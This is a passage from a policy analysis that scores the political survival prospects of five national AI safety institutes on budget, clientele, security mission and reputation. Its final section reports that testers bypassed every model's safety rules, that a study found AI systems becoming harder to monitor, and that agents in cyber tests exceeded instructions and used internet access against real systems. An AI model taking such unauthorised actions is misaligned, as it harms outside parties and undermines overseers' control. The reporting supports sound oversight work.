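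Obernolte had proposed the larger sum in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. An authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees would have to provide the money each year. Without that money, the center will have had a flat budget for three years while its workload grew and prices rose. This is more a sign that the center could lose capacity than that it could close.

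### Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo

The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, fewer than the 140 planned at its creation. The Commission reportedly started the office with €46.5 million (roughly $54 million) from existing programmes. That sum is hard to compare with the British budget because it was not a yearly allocation and the Commission pays many officials from its general administrative budget.

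The office's money comes from the EU budget, and the EU's seven-year financial framework limits spending in each broad area. The European Parliament and the member states agree a budget every year but rarely make sudden changes within the framework. The current framework ends in December 2027 and the member states must approve the next one unanimously, so within about a year the office faces its largest budget decision since its founding. The office's legal duties make the Commission unlikely to stop funding enforcement altogether. The Commission could more easily leave posts vacant or move specialists to work on other digital laws.

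South Korea's institute is part of ETRI, which has more than 2,000 employees and receives most of its money from the government. The institute's planned staff of about 30 would be little more than 1% of ETRI's workforce. ETRI could probably get through a year of reduced funding without closing the institute, but its managers could also cut the institute's share of the budget without a public decision. The clause in the AI Basic Act that allows the government to fund the institute sets no minimum amount.

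Japan's institute similarly depends on its host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The agency works to five-year plans agreed with the economy ministry, and the current one runs to March 2028. The ministry sets the agency's grant each year, but the agency can carry unspent money forward within the plan. It also earns fees from national examinations for IT engineers. This gives the agency a little financial autonomy, though the fees pay for the examinations and do not directly protect the AI institute.

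Many of the Japanese institute's first staff were on loan from other employers, who shared the burden of staffing it but could also recall them. In December 2025 ministers talked of doubling the staff as a first step towards a much larger institute. If the government pays for that expansion, the institute will depend less on borrowed staff.

### Scores for budget

An institute scores 0 if it has income outside annual political control, 1 if it has a substantial allocation for several years, 2 if it depends on a small annual earmark or a share of its host's budget, and 3 if it has no identifiable budget or a falling one.

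| Institute | Money | Staff | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year to March 2030, plus $161 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2026 | 1 |
| US center | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Probably a few dozen at most | 2 |
| EU AI Office | Share of the Commission's budget; about $54 million at the start | About 125 in 2025 | 2 |
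| Korean AI Safety Institute | Share of ETRI's budget | About 30 planned in 2024 | 2 |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Share of its host agency's budget | Two or three dozen at the start | 2 |

The EU's score could be 1, because the seven-year framework makes its host's budget the steadiest of the five. The UK would have scored 3 before October if the planned drop from £66 million to £60 million counted as a falling budget. The American score of 2 assumes that Congress keeps renewing the earmark, and one year without it would raise the score to 3.

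## Clientele

An agency's clientele is the outside groups that use its work or depend on it. An agency that relies on politicians for money needs these groups to press for its funding. Simon, Smithburg and Thompson, in a chapter on the struggle for existence, argued that agencies draw the power to survive from legislators, clients and other interested groups. They thought support in the legislature also protects an agency from its own superiors, including the president. Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, used a similar idea to explain why agencies become safer with age, and Kaufman listed loyal clients among the reasons that agencies last.

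The claim is plausible and old, but hardly anyone has measured it.

### How thin the evidence is

Lewis had no data on clientele support, so he used an agency's type of work as a stand-in. His closest approach to a direct test is the coefficient for agencies that fund themselves through sales, because their customers pay for what they get. He estimates that these agencies last about 5% longer than others, but the standard error is so large that they could last anywhere from less than a third as long to nearly four times as long.

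The other types of agency don't help much either. Regulators last longest, but the companies they regulate may oppose them as easily as support them. Greasley and Hanretty found that British bodies representing interest groups had about twice the closure risk of regulators. If an obvious clientele were enough to protect an agency, those bodies should have done better.

The best direct measurement comes from *Bureaus, Clients, and Congress*, Meier and Van Lohuizen's study of the budgets of 20 US Department of Agriculture bureaus over the fiscal years 1971 to 1976. They counted the groups that mentioned each bureau in testimony to the House and Senate subcommittees that set the bureaus' budgets. The count ran from zero for the National Agricultural Library to 216 for the Agricultural Research Service, whose supporters included woolgrowers, florists and growers of wild rice.

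Bureaus supported by more groups had faster-growing budgets and got more of what they requested. Meier and Van Lohuizen also scored how warmly each witness spoke, giving 3 points for praise of the bureau itself, 2 for support of a single programme, and negative scores to critics. Warmer testimony did not improve budgets. The strongest relationship in the study was between the number of members of Congress who testified for a bureau and its success in avoiding cuts. Bureaus that relied heavily on associations made up of other associations did worse.

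These results apply only loosely to the AI institutes. The researchers chose farm policy partly because interest groups are unusually active in it, and a growing bureau may attract supporters because it has more money to hand out. In any single year, the correlation between group support and budget growth was close to zero, ranging from −0.07 to 0.22. Meier and Van Lohuizen concluded that support increases budgets only if it continues for years, and the AI institutes have existed for two or three. A larger budget also does not guarantee survival.

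### Who makes a good defender

A group is most useful to an agency if it would lose something specific when the agency closed. Farmers who lose a crop insurance programme know what they have lost. Most people would gain a little from safer AI models, but few would notice if a testing institute closed. The group also has to be organised, since a hundred researchers with separate grants have less influence than one association that speaks for them.

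Finally, clients can help an agency survive only if the politicians in charge listen to them. Even having committees of Congress as clients did not help the Office of Technology Assessment once its strongest supporters had lost their majority.

Even a good defender of an agency may care more about its work than about the organisation, and the work usually moves to another agency after a closure. Ronald Reagan's plan to eliminate the Department of Education, for example, would have divided its functions among existing bodies. A minister who promises clients that their service will continue removes much of their reason to oppose the closure.

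An agency's supporters sometimes want it to end. Lewis observes that when the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced its predecessors, the advocates of tougher drug enforcement lost "their" agencies but got something better.

### The campaign to save DSIT

In July 2026 organised groups publicly defended DSIT but failed to save it. On Friday 17 July the Financial Times reported that Andy Burnham, the incoming prime minister, planned to abolish the department. Over the weekend techUK, the main trade association for British technology companies, published an open letter with the Startup Coalition, which represents young companies. ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped* quotes their warning that breaking up the department's work would "slow momentum" and send a "terrible signal" to the industry. Burnham took office on Monday, and by 9:40 the next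 morning the government had confirmed the abolition (The Stack, 2026).

Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026) also reported objections from the head of Universities UK, which represents universities, and from Matt Clifford, who had advised the two previous prime ministers on AI. Ian Hogarth, the institute's own chair, said that such reorganisations distract departments for about a year, and named the institute among DSIT's achievements. DG Trésor, the economic department of the French finance ministry, described the British technology sector's reaction as almost unanimously negative.

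One trade body, UKAI, disagreed. Its head, Tim Flagg, thought a larger department, or a place "at the very heart of the Cabinet Office", might give AI more weight, though he worried about distraction and delay. The institute got roughly the kind of placement he described.

The episode suggests that public opposition from a well-organised industry is not enough to save an agency. It is a less convincing test of whether dependent clients can save one. The reorganisation would have inconvenienced technology companies, but few relied on DSIT for anything another department couldn't provide. Universities depended on it far more, because £8.8 billion of its £13.9 billion budget in 2025/26 went to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. They lost the department, but their funder survived and moved elsewhere in government. The campaigners also had only a weekend to change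 the mind of a politician who had probably already decided.

In return, the sector saw Kanishka Narayan become AI minister with a right to attend cabinet. The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, welcomed the appointment in *Dissecting DSIT* and called him a friend, so the industry still has someone in government who listens.

The letter shows less support for the AI institute than it appears to. The signatories mentioned the institute as one of four items and called it the "AI Safety Institute", a name it had dropped 17 months earlier. Nobody had proposed closing it. The Treasury gave it more money in October, probably more because of ministers' own interest in the institute than because of the July campaign.

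### Who needs the British institute

The British institute's most visible users are the developers whose models it tests. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none that the US center found. A company that learns of a weakness before criminals do gets a specific benefit at no charge, but it could hire a private tester if the institute closed.

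Researchers with grants from the institute have more to lose. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Its partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Grant holders are a natural clientele, but they are scattered over many universities and have not campaigned as a group. Several other government bodies use the institute's findings, and Transformer reports that the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. Civil servants rarely lobby in public, though their advice to ministers may matter more than an open letter.

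In September the companies withheld new models at the White House's request, which showed that a developer will put its own government first even if it values the institute's work.

### The US center's supporters

The center has had more public lobbying on its behalf than any of the other four. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write it into law by the end of the year, but Congress did not do so.

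The next appeal came in April 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 25 co-signatories asked the leaders of the House committee that decides NIST's budget for more money for both NIST and the center. The co-signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, the software company Workday and several organisations that campaign on AI safety, but none of the leading AI developers.

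The signatories presented the center as a way to keep America's lead in AI and carry out the administration's own plans, which was sensible given who was in power. Most of the letter, however, is about NIST's century of work on standards and its widely used framework for managing AI risks. If the administration closed the center and left NIST alone, the signatories would be disappointed, but most would lose nothing they use day to day.

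The center's supporters in Congress, who come from both parties, probably matter more to its survival, judging by the farm bureaus. So far they have kept its earmark but not increased it.

Some of the center's supporters might end it in the formal sense. The House bill calls for a study of moving it out of NIST, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon. If Congress moved the center, renamed it and gave it new functions in one law, the change would count as a termination under Lewis's definition, even though supporters would see it as a step up.

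Meanwhile the center is losing part of its audience, because outside researchers and smaller companies could use its evaluations only while it published them. If it ends up writing only for officials, the sitting administration will be its only client, and groups outside government will have less reason to defend it. Losing the freedom to publish could therefore raise the risk of closure later.

### When the companies under test are the defenders

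OpenAI is the most prominent company to have asked for a stronger center in 2026. According to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company's chief executive spent a week in Washington in early June. He urged lawmakers to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and to hire scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons, and to reject any rule requiring developers to get federal approval before a release. An executive order had just asked companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before launch, and Altman wanted the process to stay voluntary.

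A developer would like this arrangement because the tests are free, a good result reassures customers, and the center has no power to delay a product. A developer can also point to the center when lawmakers propose something stricter, as Altman more or less did.

Such a clientele could distort the center's work. If staff believe their budget depends on the goodwill of a few companies, they may hesitate to publish a damaging result or ask for legal powers. The companies may defend the center's existence and funding while caring little about its independence. That would lower the risk of termination but not the risk of hollowing out, which could rise.

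OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence against the most cynical reading, that it only wanted a harmless tester. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 September that the company now wanted binding national rules, including independent assessment and an evaluation before release. The same month, one of OpenAI's top executives endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But private auditors could carry out such reviews, so support for audits does not necessarily mean support for the center.

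An agency's protection also depends on who defends it. Collin Burns reportedly lost the director's job because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and while that hostility lasts, an endorsement from the company could do the center more harm than good. The administration may be more receptive to OpenAI, but a center that depends on one company's standing with one president is poorly protected.

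The British institute has a milder version of the same problem. Its testers also rely on voluntary access, and some of the companies they test help pay for research the institute organises. But its much larger budget comes from the Treasury, and it has other users inside government.

### Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo

The EU AI Office can fine the companies it deals with, so it makes opponents as well as clients. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice on complying with the act, although most of its large competitors signed.

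Civil society groups, by contrast, want strict enforcement. In November 2025 more than 100 of them signed a statement against weakening the EU's digital laws, shortly before the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. These groups have influence in the European Parliament, but few would lose anything material if another part of the Commission took over the work.

Companies that build products on other firms' models come closer to being dependent clients. The act entitles them to technical information from the model's developer and lets them complain to the AI Office if they think a developer has broken the rules. Many of them are small, and industry groups have mostly complained about the cost of compliance.

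Opposition to the rules may not endanger the office itself. The Commission's proposal to delay some obligations would also have given the office more AI systems to supervise, partly because companies would rather deal with one regulator than with 27 national ones. Opponents can ask for softer rules without closing the agency that applies them, which may help explain why regulators in Lewis's data last long despite opposition.

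South Korea's institute launched in November 2024 with a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies that would work with it on safety research and evaluation. Large domestic AI developers have reason to value the institute because it can test models in Korean and help them meet the AI Basic Act. Membership requires little of them, though, and they could get similar help from ETRI if the institute closed. The consortium has no public record of lobbying for the institute comparable to the American letters.

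Some partners of Japan's institute lend it staff, and they get a small but specific benefit when those employees return knowing how the government thinks about AI. The institute has also set up a working group in which companies try out safety evaluations in fields such as healthcare and robotics. Its most important clients are still the ministries that direct it, and their support helps as long as they agree with one another. Companies in both Japan and Korea often prefer speaking privately with a ministry to signing an open letter, so their public silence is weaker evidence of indifference than it would be in Washington.

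### Scores for clientele

An institute scores 0 if organised groups depend on it and have defended it, 1 if groups have lobbied in public without depending on it, 2 if it has partners who have not lobbied, and 3 if the sitting government is its only client.

| Institute | Who would lose by its closure | Who has spoken up | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Grant holders, developers, other government bodies | techUK, the Startup Coalition and the institute's chair, July 2026 | 1 |
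| US center | Developers, users of its published evaluations | More than 60 organisations, October 2024; 26 organisations, April 2026; OpenAI, June 2026 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Companies that build on others' models | Civil society groups, for the act more than the office; some companies against the rules | 1 |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | Consortium of 24 organisations | No prominent public campaign | 2 |
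| Japanese AI Safety Institute | Ministries, employers who lend staff, companies in its working group | No prominent public campaign | 2 |

None of the five institutes scores 0. The UK institute comes closest because its grant holders already depend on it and would only have to organise. The American score is the most likely to get worse, and would rise to 3 if the center kept reporting only to officials and its outside supporters lost interest. The gap between the two Asian institutes and the rest is the least certain part of the table, since it may reflect different lobbying habits more than different levels of support.

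## A security mission

In 2025 the British and American governments both refocused their AI institutes on national security. Politicians who promise to cut government seldom promise to cut defence, so the new purpose might make the institutes harder to close. No survival study has tested whether security work protects an agency. The nearest evidence concerns American agencies in wartime, and some of it suggests the opposite.

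### Why security work might protect an agency

Most large parties want to look strong on defence, so a security agency is less likely to look like one party's project and should be less affected by a change of government. The mission might also win over politicians who dislike regulation but worry about hackers and foreign weapons.

Security work also brings powerful customers. A defence ministry or an intelligence service has a large budget and regular access to the head of government, and it can object to a closure long before any trade association hears of the plan. Such customers may also bring money, and size may matter more than Lewis's data suggested. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) followed the same 142 independent American agencies as van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, and found that the quarter with the smallest budgets had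 about three times the termination risk of the rest.

But a strong customer can decide to do the work itself. In 1999 the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small body of security experts that Congress had created in 1961.

Secrecy might help as well. In the model by Carpenter and Lewis, politicians can only count the losses they see. In the earlier example, an agency causes two units of loss a year, and its excess over the average agency reaches the limit of 3 units in year two. If half its losses stay hidden, its visible excess grows by only 0.5 units a year and it lasts until year six. If politicians know that all secretive agencies hide some failures, and so halve the average they compare it with, it lasts until year four, still twice as long as an open agency.

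The weakness in this argument is that secrecy mostly keeps information from legislators and reporters, while the minister who can close an agency can usually ask for the files. Staying out of the newspapers may still help an agency survive, given what James and colleagues found about press coverage.

### What the survival studies measured

Researchers have sorted agencies by type of work, but never treated security as a type. Lewis's 2004 study separates regulators, agencies that fund themselves through sales, and agencies that judge disputes. Greasley and Hanretty sort British bodies into regulation, probity, expertise and representation. They put both the Defence Nuclear Safety Committee and the Apple and Pear Research Council under expertise, so their estimates can't show whether defence work affected survival. Kuipers and colleagues compare findings from twelve studies on 13 factors,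 none of which is security.

The gap would be easy to fill, at least for the United States, because Lewis's data already include the Defense Intelligence Agency and other security bodies. A researcher could mark them and rerun his models. For now, the closest to a direct result is the Dutch finding that a minister from a different party made reorganisation more likely at Defence. That finding covers one ministry in one country, but it does not support the expectation that security units will be left alone.

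### Agencies in wartime

Lewis counted the Korean War (1950 to 1953), the Vietnam War (1965 to 1975) and the Gulf War (1991) as wartime, which makes up 16 of his 52 years. His coefficient implies that the hazard rate of American agencies in those years was 2.6 times the peacetime rate, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.6. Given his average of 3.8 closures per 100 agency-years, that means roughly 2.5 in peacetime and 6.6 in wartime.

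Congress has historically given presidents wide freedom to reorganise the government for a war, and Lewis thinks presidents use it to move agencies and tasks around as they mobilise. War therefore endangers agencies even when nobody is hostile to them. Carpenter and Lewis get the same coefficient, but from nearly the same data, so their result is not independent confirmation.

Boin and colleagues found no such effect. Their ratio for war years is 0.91, with a range of about 0.5 to 1.5, which excludes Lewis's estimate. They also counted the Second World War and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, so 41% of their agency-years fall in wartime.

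The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Boin and colleagues studied only independent agencies, while a president who mobilises for war mostly rearranges the departments. Presidents have also had less freedom to reorganise agencies since the procedure for reorganization plans lapsed in the 1980s, and nearly all of Lewis's war years came before that. The biggest security reorganisation of recent decades, which created the Department of Homeland Security, hardly appears in either dataset, because Lewis's data end in 1997 and Boin and colleagues left out bureaus inside departments. When the department opened in 2003, the government split the Immigration and Naturalization Service into several new bodies but moved the Coast Guard across whole and kept its name.

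Vietnam supplies 11 of Lewis's 16 war years, so his wartime figure also reflects whatever else happened between 1965 and 1975, including changes that had nothing to do with the fighting. For example, the mergers that produced the Drug Enforcement Administration in 1973 came from Richard Nixon's drug policy.

Lewis's figure covers all agencies, so it can't show whether wars are harder on security agencies than on others. In his appendix, he limits the analysis to the 247 agencies with usable budget figures, which excludes many foreign affairs and defence agencies because they have no budget line of their own. The wartime ratio then falls from 2.6 to 2.1. That would fit with wars disturbing security agencies more than others, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and other agencies dropped out too.

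The finding matters for the AI institutes mainly because an emergency need not be a war. After a serious AI incident, a president or prime minister might want to gather all the government's model testers into one new organisation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that a frightening event could create sudden interest in strengthening the US center. Its security mission would then make it an obvious candidate for merging into another organisation, which could count as a termination even if its staff gained money and influence.

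### Changing the mission

Boin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agencies that adapt survive longer. For each year, they compared an agency's stated purposes in the *United States Government Manual* with those of the year before and counted each addition or removal as a change of mission. Forty-two of the 142 agencies never changed, while 13 changed at least 20 times. Overall, mission changes had no clear effect on survival.

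Timing did seem to matter. Agencies that changed their mission the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had 7.4 times the usual risk of termination, and those that changed two years before had about four times the usual risk. Those that changed two years after had about an eighth. Boin and colleagues conclude that it is safer for an agency to wait for orders, because a change nobody asked for draws attention and suggests that something is wrong.

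The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. The study's summary statistics imply that only about five closures occurred in the years that produce the figure of 7.4. Managers may also rewrite an agency's mission because they see a hostile law coming, in which case the danger caused the rewriting.

The British and American institutes changed their missions because ministers told them to, which is close to the behaviour the study recommends. But the study counts only acts of Congress as orders, so it would not code these changes as ordered. If Congress wrote the US center into law in 2027, the change of June 2025 would fall into the dangerous group. That would be an absurd reading of a law meant to protect the center, so the sevenfold figure is a poor guide to either institute's prospects.

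### London

Peter Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the institute would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute would assess the most advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Its new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

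In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. That seems mostly right, since the institute was already testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking. The main changes were that it gained partners and gave up some subjects.

No law requires any of this. A minister could end the partnerships, and the defence laboratory could hire its own AI testers. Security status doesn't guarantee that a unit will stay in its department either. The government decided to move the Investment Security Unit out of the Cabinet Office, for example.

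### Washington

The US center was working with security agencies before security became its mission. In November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the election, it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop common methods and test models together for risks in areas such as nuclear, biological and cyber security.

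The security mission did not protect the center from criticism. When Howard Lutnick overhauled it in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The new administration evidently saw the Biden-era security work as partisan too, so the security label alone had not made the center acceptable to both parties.

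The taskforce nevertheless survived the overhaul, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The administration dropped the center's name and much of its language but kept and expanded the part that served the Pentagon and the energy laboratories. This is the best evidence from any of the five institutes that having security customers helps an institute survive.

According to NIST, the center's current mission is to evaluate models, look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and develop tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It is also industry's main contact in government and is supposed to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Because its national security evaluations are unclassified, the most sensitive testing falls to agencies with their own laboratories and secure computers, and one of them could eventually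 take over the rest of the testing.

The House bill would strengthen the center's security mission, and it takes one definition from the National Security Act of 1947. With regular customers in the security agencies and a legal duty to evaluate models, the center would have the strongest security mandate of the five institutes.

### Brussels, Tokyo and Seoul

The EU AI Office examines many of the same dangers as the London institute but cannot have the same customers. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. The code of practice for these developers singles out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

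The EU treaties, however, leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The intelligence services that might rely on the AI Office's findings answer to 27 national governments, which are reluctant to give up control over security. The office is therefore unlikely to gain a defender like the Pentagon, which supports the US center, though it has less need for one because its task is written into law.

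Japan's institute has many overseers, including the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat, which serves the prime minister. The institute's host has long worked on cybersecurity. But security is one of the institute's many concerns. Its guide to evaluating AI systems has ten headings, including security, fairness, privacy and data quality. Japanese defence officials have some say over the institute but, judging by its published work, little reason to depend on it.

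The Korean institute has the most civilian mandate. The AI Basic Act defines the institute's purpose as protecting people's lives, bodies and property and maintaining trust in AI, and it excludes AI used solely for defence or national security. ETRI, the institute's host, also has an affiliate for national security research, so Korean security agencies can already get technical help elsewhere.

### The price of a security mission

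A security mission narrows what an institute may study. The British institute stopped studying bias and freedom of speech. The American center's stated mission is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as an AI system escaping human control, do not fit that description well. The center still employs people who know the subject, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on model alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

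An institute with a narrower remit also loses some potential defenders. Groups that campaign against discrimination by algorithms have much less reason to care about the British institute now than they did in 2024. The defence laboratory is probably a better ally than they would have been, so the exchange may be worthwhile, but it leaves the institute with fewer supporters outside government.

Security work also tends to stay private. The American halt in publishing seems to have been selective, since NIST still posted an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026. A center that can publish only on foreign models is more useful to the government than to the public.

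Political control tightens for a similar reason, since presidents and prime ministers expect to direct security policy themselves. The White House's request for informal reports from the center fits that expectation. Its September request to keep new American models from British testers does too, because a government that regards model testing as a security matter has a reason to put its own testers first. The security mission may thus have made the institutes in London and Washington harder to abolish while giving political leaders more control over them.

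### Scores for security mission

An institute scores 0 if it has a legal security duty and standing security customers, 1 if it has formal partnerships with security bodies, 2 if security is one of several named aims, and 3 if it has no security mission.

| Institute | Security mission | Security partners or overseers | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Main purpose since February 2025 | Defence laboratory, Home Office, National Cyber Security Centre | 1 |
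| US center | Main testing task since June 2025, alongside help for industry | More than ten agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Public security, as one part of systemic risk | None at EU level comparable to a national security service | 2 |
| Korean AI Safety Institute | None in its founding law | No formal partnership | 3 |
| Japanese AI Safety Institute | One of ten headings in its evaluation guide | Defence ministry and National Security Secretariat among its overseers | 2 |

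Korea's 3 is the most debatable score, because a laboratory that tests models for misuse does some security work regardless of its legal mandate. The security column also deserves less weight than the legal basis column, which draws on evidence from hundreds of agencies, because it rests only on a plausible argument and the survival of one American taskforce.

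## Reputation

An agency's clients defend it because they would lose something if it closed. People who would lose nothing may also defend it if they think it does important work well. An agency's reputation is what these groups believe about its competence, integrity and usefulness. Political scientists have a detailed theory of how a good reputation gives an agency power, but much less evidence that it keeps the agency open.

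### How agencies win freedom from politicians

The theory comes mainly from Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who built the learning model with Lewis. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) examines why some American agencies a century ago got their way against powerful politicians. He calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they think best and politicians defer to them despite preferring something else.

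His best-known case is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, who wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, soon to be Speaker of the House, denounced the plan and called Pinchot's bureau "a cheat and a fraud". Pinchot publicised the bureau's work, persuaded much of the press that nobody else knew as much about forestry, and assembled a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers. Congress approved the transfer in 1905. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that were not in the law.

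A year later Harvey Wiley, the department's chief chemist, won a national food and drug law after a twenty-year campaign. More than a hundred organisations backed him, from the American Medical Association to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, and they kept defending his bureau after the law passed. The Post Office similarly got Congress to accept parcel delivery and savings banks, once its officials had reduced the deficit that made Congress doubt them.

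The Interior Department is Carpenter's counterexample. It paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state, which gave it a larger clientele than almost any other agency, but it mostly did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted. Its Reclamation Service wasted the money Congress had given it to irrigate the West, and Congress responded by putting the service's projects under outside review.

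Carpenter draws two conditions from these cases. Audiences must believe the agency can do something better than anyone else, and its supporters must come from several parties, classes and interests. He also thinks a strong reputation requires real ability. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) later defined reputation as a set of beliefs about an organisation's capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by several audiences.

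Researchers who use the theory usually divide those beliefs into four kinds: whether an agency gets results, whether it has the technical expertise for its job, whether it follows the law and fair procedures, and whether it behaves decently and protects those who depend on it. A laboratory can have an excellent reputation for expertise and a weak one for following the law and fair procedures.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Wiley's bureau, is the modern example. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* treats the agency's reputation as the main source of its power over the drug industry. In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the agency's powers. In Harvard's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter attributes the agency's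 public standing to the belief that it has kept people safe and generally "gets it right". He also thinks its reputation constrains it, since an agency known for caution finds it hard to move faster.

Carpenter studied agencies' autonomy, though, rather than their survival. The Interior Department lost its forests and some of its freedom, but it still exists, as does the Reclamation Service, now called the Bureau of Reclamation. His cases therefore suggest that a poor reputation tends to weaken an agency rather than end it. They also come from one country over a few decades, and it is easy to credit a successful agency with a good reputation in hindsight.

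### Reputation and target scores

James and colleagues found that British executive agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, describe an older view that a strong leader and a record of high performance shield a young agency from politicians. The British result is the most direct test of the claim about performance, and it doesn't support it.

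Target scores capture little of an agency's reputation. The targets typically cover things like cost and speed of service, and hardly anyone outside the department reads the results, so an agency can meet them all and remain unknown. The libel case that led the head of the National Lottery regulator to resign in 1998 badly damaged the regulator's standing but would not have appeared in any target. The British finding therefore mostly shows that ministers don't close agencies for poor scores, and leaves open whether they hesitate to close one that outsiders admire.

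The closest the survival studies come to measuring admiration is press attention, which raised the risk of closure in Britain, but that attention can be hostile or merely frequent. One case suggests that experts' esteem isn't enough to protect an agency. Scientists and foreign parliaments thought highly of the Office of Technology Assessment, but the new Republican majority in Congress did not, and its opinion decided the budget.

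Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen add that a good record may stop helping an agency when political priorities change, because those in charge can suddenly see the same routine work differently. Support from more than one party therefore matters a great deal in Carpenter's theory, and it is the main thing to look for in the five institutes' records.

### London

The UK institute has the largest public record of the four that only do testing and research. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of leading models. The institute reported good news as well as bad, which makes it easier to trust on both. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could get round the safety rules of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general method grew from minutes to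 several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase.

The AI Security Institute's output in 2026 was steady and often useful to people outside government. In one study, it found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. The institute also tested whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, and in June it released part of its evaluation software.

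The AI Security Institute's monitoring study of December 2026 is a good example of how it builds technical credibility. Developers often use one AI system to watch another by reading the second system's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. This oversight is more important because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May the institute published a paper on how such oversight might become harder, and it then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The researchers had checked their own forecast within seven months and admitted that they had partly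 underestimated the problem.

They could do this only because developers let them test models before release. That access is most of what makes the institute unique in Carpenter's sense, and the White House interrupted it in September. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective" but think it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profit groups, and they would like it to rely less on early access. Its free testing software, Inspect, gives it a second claim to be unique, since several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it. Many of these users are competitors or foreign organisations with no reason to flatter a British agency, so their use of Inspect is better evidence of the institute's standing than praise from ministers.

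The institute also had a public failure in August, when it disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions during its cyber tests. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the testers gave the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. It resumed most of the work around the end of September.

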